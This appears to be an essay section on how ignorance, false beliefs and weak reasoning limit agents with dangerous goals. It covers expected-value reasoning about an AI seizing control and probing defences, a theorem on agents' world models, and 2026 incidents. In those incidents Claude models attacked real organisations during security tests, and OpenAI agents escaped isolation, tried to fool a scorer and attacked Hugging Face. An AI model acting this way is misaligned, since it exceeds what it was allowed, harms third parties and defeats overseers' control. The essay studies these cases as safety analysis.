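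The agent's estimate may also differ from its true chance of success.

| Agent | Its estimate | True chance | What it does | Value of trying, by its estimate | True average value of trying |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rightly cautious | 50% | 50% | Waits | −40 | −40 |
| Underconfident | 50% | 95% | Waits | −40 | 5 |
| Overconfident | 95% | 50% | Tries | 5 | −40 |
| Rightly confident | 95% | 95% | Tries | 5 | 5 |

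The underconfident agent could probably take control already, and it refrains only because it underestimates its chance of success. It would stop behaving well as soon as somebody corrected that estimate.

The overconfident agent tries too soon. Half of its attempts succeed, and the other half fail and reveal a goal that people might otherwise have missed. The −40 measures only the agent's own loss. People who live near it are much worse off than if it had judged its chances correctly and waited. If its true chance of success were 5%, nearly every attempt would fail and give people a useful warning.

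An agent that is unsure whether an attempt would succeed has a reason to find out first, and somebody might notice it probing the defences. If the rightly cautious agent could learn the outcome in advance, it would try only in the half of cases where it would succeed, for an average value of 0.5 × 10 = 5. It would therefore accept any loss below 5 to find out. An agent that is 99.9% sure of success expects 9.9 without checking and 9.99 with it, so it has little reason to check.

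A false belief can also cause harm when the agent has no dangerous goal. A demolition robot that wrongly believes a building is empty may kill someone while doing the job its owners gave it.

### How wrong a capable agent can be

The overconfident agent is wrong by 45 percentage points, and an agent that mistaken seems unlikely to be able to threaten anyone. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) makes this intuition precise by proving that an agent can succeed at a wide range of long tasks only if its choices contain an accurate model of its environment.

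The environment has a finite number of states, and each action leads from one state to others with fixed probabilities. The agent can get from any state to any other, and it always sees which state it is in. A goal can be a series of subgoals in a set order, or a choice between several such series. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either carry out every step of a repair or find an engineer and report the fault. The depth of a goal is the number of subgoals in its longest series.

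Richens and colleagues define a bounded agent by a failure rate δ and a maximum goal depth n. For every goal of depth n or less, it must satisfy

P(the agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(the best possible agent achieves it)

If the best possible robot would get the machine repaired or reported 80% of the time, a robot with a failure rate of 0.1 must do so at least 72% of the time. The definition requires only this competence, so the agent's preferences need not satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

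The proof works by having the agent choose between two incompatible goals and noting which one it pursues. Suppose a door opens on 70% of pushes, and someone asks a perfect agent to push it ten times and bring about one of two results, "it opens at most k times" or "it opens more than k times". The agent will aim for "more than k" when k is 6 or less and "at most k" when k is 7 or more. The switch at 7 shows that the agent acts on a probability of about 70%. A thousand pushes would give a much more precise estimate, which is why deeper goals give a more accurate model.

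Anyone who can question the agent in this way can calculate every probability P in the environment, with an error of at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The table applies this formula to three cases.

| Maximum goal depth | Event with a 50% chance, failure rate 0.1 | Event with a 50% chance, failure rate 0.9 | Event with a 1% chance, failure rate 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | 24 points | 71 points | 4.7 points |
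| 101 | 7 points | 22 points | 1.5 points |
| 1,001 | 2.4 points | 7 points | 0.5 points |

Even an agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one must have an accurate model if its goals are deep enough.

The theorem is not useful for agents whose goals have a depth of 1, so Richens and colleagues prove a separate result for agents that look only one step ahead. Even if such an agent always chooses perfectly, its choices don't limit what any of the probabilities could be. An agent that always takes the more reliable of two doors needs to know only which door is better, so it would make the same choice whether the doors worked 90% and 80% of the time or 20% and 10%.

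The researchers also tested a simpler version of their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The models extracted from their choices were still accurate on average, and the average error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the depth of the goals the agents had mastered.

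Richens and colleagues point out that an agent can use an accurate model of the world to plan for any well-defined objective, which includes goals that nobody assigned. Training an agent to do a wide range of useful work therefore also corrects many of the beliefs it would rely on if it pursued a harmful goal.

### Where false beliefs can remain

The theorem rules out gross errors about common events that the agent's tasks depend on, but it leaves more room for errors about rare ones. With a goal depth of 101 and a failure rate of 0.1, the permitted error for a one-in-a-hundred event is larger than the probability itself, so an agent could act as if the event never happened. An attempt to seize control would be a rare event for any agent, so the theorem leaves more room for errors about that too.

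An agent can also know how its environment works and be wrong about the state it is in. The misinformed walker knows that closed cafés sell no coffee, but it thinks this one is open. The theorem does not cover such mistakes, because it assumes the agent sees the whole state. Richens and colleagues say it is unclear what an agent would have to learn about hidden facts to be equally flexible. An agent's chance of seizing control depends largely on such facts, including who is watching and how they would respond. Even a very capable agent could therefore believe its chance is 95% when it is 50%.

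Another assumption is that the probabilities stay fixed. If the environment changes after training, the agent's model may be out of date. Richens and Everitt showed in earlier work that adapting to such changes requires knowledge of causes, but an agent can pursue new goals in a familiar environment without all of it. If two things always change together, the agent may plan well without knowing which one causes the other, then go wrong when somebody changes one separately. The medical AI that had never seen a drug alter blood pressure was in this position.

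The extracted model also describes the environment, and the agent's own beliefs may differ from it. If an agent knows a great deal but plans badly, its choices reveal less than it knows. Richens and colleagues can recover the agent's own model, true or false, if they assume that the agent acts almost as well as possible according to that model. But they must also know which goals the agent is pursuing. An agent that was secretly waiting for a chance to seize control might answer every question about doors honestly and still conceal how likely it thought it was to succeed.

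### Models that mistook real targets for an exercise

Two sets of incidents in 2026 involved AI agents that held false beliefs. In July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during security tests. In each test, the model's task was to break into another machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the models were told in the prompt that they were in a simulation and had no internet access. They were actually online, because Anthropic and its testing partner had misunderstood each other. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which a model had reached a real organisation.

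At first, all three models took the real systems for part of the exercise. They reacted differently when signs appeared that the targets were real:

- **Claude Opus 4.7** attacked the same company in four runs. In each run it eventually recognised that the system was real, and in two it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. It never stopped for that reason.
- **Claude Mythos 5** noted early on that its plan would be a real attack, and wrong, if it was on the real internet. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the systems gave the year as 2026. The harmful software that it released ran on 15 real systems.
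- **An internal research model** assumed for most of its run that everything was simulated. It then found that its target had no connection to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped without being asked.

The models' original belief that they were in a simulation was reasonable, since the prompt said they were. Realistic details were weak evidence against it, because security tests often include them. If a detail is as likely in a simulation as in the real world, seeing it should not make either more probable. Mythos 5's later belief is harder to excuse, because imperfect reasoning stopped it from correcting its mistake. Anthropic thinks a human in its place would probably have realised that the software was going to a real site.

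A false belief that a target is simulated also has to be very strong to justify attacking it. Suppose a model values winning the exercise at 10 and harm to a real organisation at −1,000. If it is 95% sure that the target is simulated, attacking has an expected value of 10 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −40. It should attack only if it is more than 99% sure. A model that attacks at 95% must care less about the harm or have failed to weigh it.

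Anthropic wrote in July that it had seen no evidence of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment. It also warned against drawing firm conclusions from three isolated incidents. In September, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) added a fourth, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

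The September study puts more of the blame on the models. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models' 'biased reasoning'* reports that the study attributes their harmful actions to "biased reasoning" and "recklessness". noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* says this contradicts the July account, in which a misconfiguration had fooled the models. According to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, a commentary on the company, a critic has pointed out that Anthropic told Congress the misconfiguration caused the incidents and later withdrew the statement.

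SC Media also describes what Opus 4.6 thought its target was. After accidentally making its task impossible and failing eight times to end the exercise, the model looked for another way to finish and broke into a third party's machine. It considered in only 1% of its reasoning passages that the target might be an unrelated third party. When Anthropic questioned it afterwards, it called the machine a target built for the exercise 79% of the time, and a real machine that was still part of the exercise 21% of the time. Later answers are weaker evidence of a belief than reasoning during the attack, but here the two roughly agree.

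The three limits therefore explain part of what happened. The false belief explains the first steps in every incident, and the research model's decision to stop suggests that the belief had kept it going. But Opus 4.7 carried on after recognising that its target was real, so ignorance of that fact cannot explain the rest of its attack.

### Agents that knew they were out of bounds

OpenAI's agents made a different mistake when they attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, in the same month. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) covers 7 to 13 July. OpenAI had given tens of thousands of agents tasks from ExploitGym, a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to retrieve a secret code by exploiting one particular flaw in a program, and under the instructions any other method would count as a failure. Many of the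 tasks were unintentionally impossible. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of the programs cannot be exploited in the intended way.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. They then worked out how to calculate the secret codes without exploiting the flaw, which took them less than four hours, according to Ryan Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators.

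METR understands that the agents could have got full marks by handing in those codes. The agents did not know this. They had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and concluded that an automatic scorer would read the record of their actions and reject any code obtained the wrong way. OpenAI had not included that check, but the agents spent days trying to fool it, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face that grew out of this effort.

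METR examined the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. Of these, 97 showed an interest in how the scorer worked or in gaining access to it, and this was the main motive for about 60. About 30 mainly wanted solutions or other agents' records. Some thought they might be able to reach part of the scoring system through Hugging Face. Some also thought Hugging Face might host the programs they had to exploit, and METR could not determine why. AI systems produced these figures by classifying the agents' reasoning, and METR did not have time to check them in detail.

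METR found no case of an agent concluding that the attack was part of its task, and many agents wrote that it was out of bounds. One acknowledged this and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." A few held back, including one that called the activity malicious and refused to take part. In discussing the agents' motives, METR does not say how many considered whether Hugging Face's systems were real. In the reasoning it quotes, the agents treat the systems as real, and one hesitated to email a "real researcher" because this might be social engineering.

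The false belief was hard to correct because an agent's run ended when it handed in its answer, so it could not find out how the scorer had treated the answer and then tell the others. Some agents gave up their own chance of success to send back information about the scorer after their runs had ended, much as the agent described earlier would accept a loss to learn its chances of seizing control. They still never discovered that the check was missing.

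If OpenAI had told the agents how it scored them, many would have lost their main reason for attacking Hugging Face. They might then have handed in the calculated codes, and OpenAI would have seen many excellent scores. The agents' false belief about scoring at least partly caused the attack, but it exposed a willingness to cheat that a true belief might have hidden. Nobody has tested this, and the agents had other motives too, such as helping one another.

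The investigation had limits. Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research, a safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI. They relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts, and those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. They could not question the other model, which accounted for about 95% of the attacking agents. Their work did not cover how training had produced the behaviour.

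### How long each limit lasts

When agents can communicate, something one of them learns can quickly reach all the others. On the morning of 11 July, one agent found a way into Hugging Face's systems and another posted it where the rest could read it. Within hours, the share of agents on the message board taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%. Their tasks had not changed, and nothing suggests that their goals had. Someone observing these agents the day before would have seen most of them working on something else.

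Inaccurate beliefs usually take longer to correct than ignorance, and how long depends on how confident the agent is. The overconfident agent, which is 95% sure its attempt would succeed, falls back to the 90% threshold after seeing evidence that is 2.1 times as likely if the attempt would fail as if it would succeed. An agent that is 99.9% sure needs evidence that is 111 times as likely. The agent may also be unable to get the evidence, as OpenAI's agents were, or may explain it away, as Mythos 5 did when it interpreted the systems running its software as actors in the simulation. A test that supplies the missing information therefore works only if the agent believes that information.

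New facts do not correct imperfect reasoning. If seizing control takes 50 steps and an agent plans only 20 ahead, it will never consider the attempt, whatever it learns about the defences. More computing time might extend its plans the same day, while a deeper weakness might last until developers train a better model. Developers control this limit more directly than the others, since they decide how much computation and training a system gets. But they have strong reasons to provide more of both, because short-sighted systems are less useful.

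Better reasoning also weakens the other two limits, ignorance and false beliefs. An agent that plans well can work out which facts it lacks and how to get them, and it can notice when its beliefs don't fit what it has seen. Mythos 5, for example, already had much of the evidence it needed to conclude that it was on the real internet.

How much correcting a false belief reduces the danger depends on what the agent wants. The internal research model stopped when it realised that its target was real. The overconfident agent would also hold back if it learned that its true chance of taking control was 50%, but it would still want control and would try again once its chance passed 90%.
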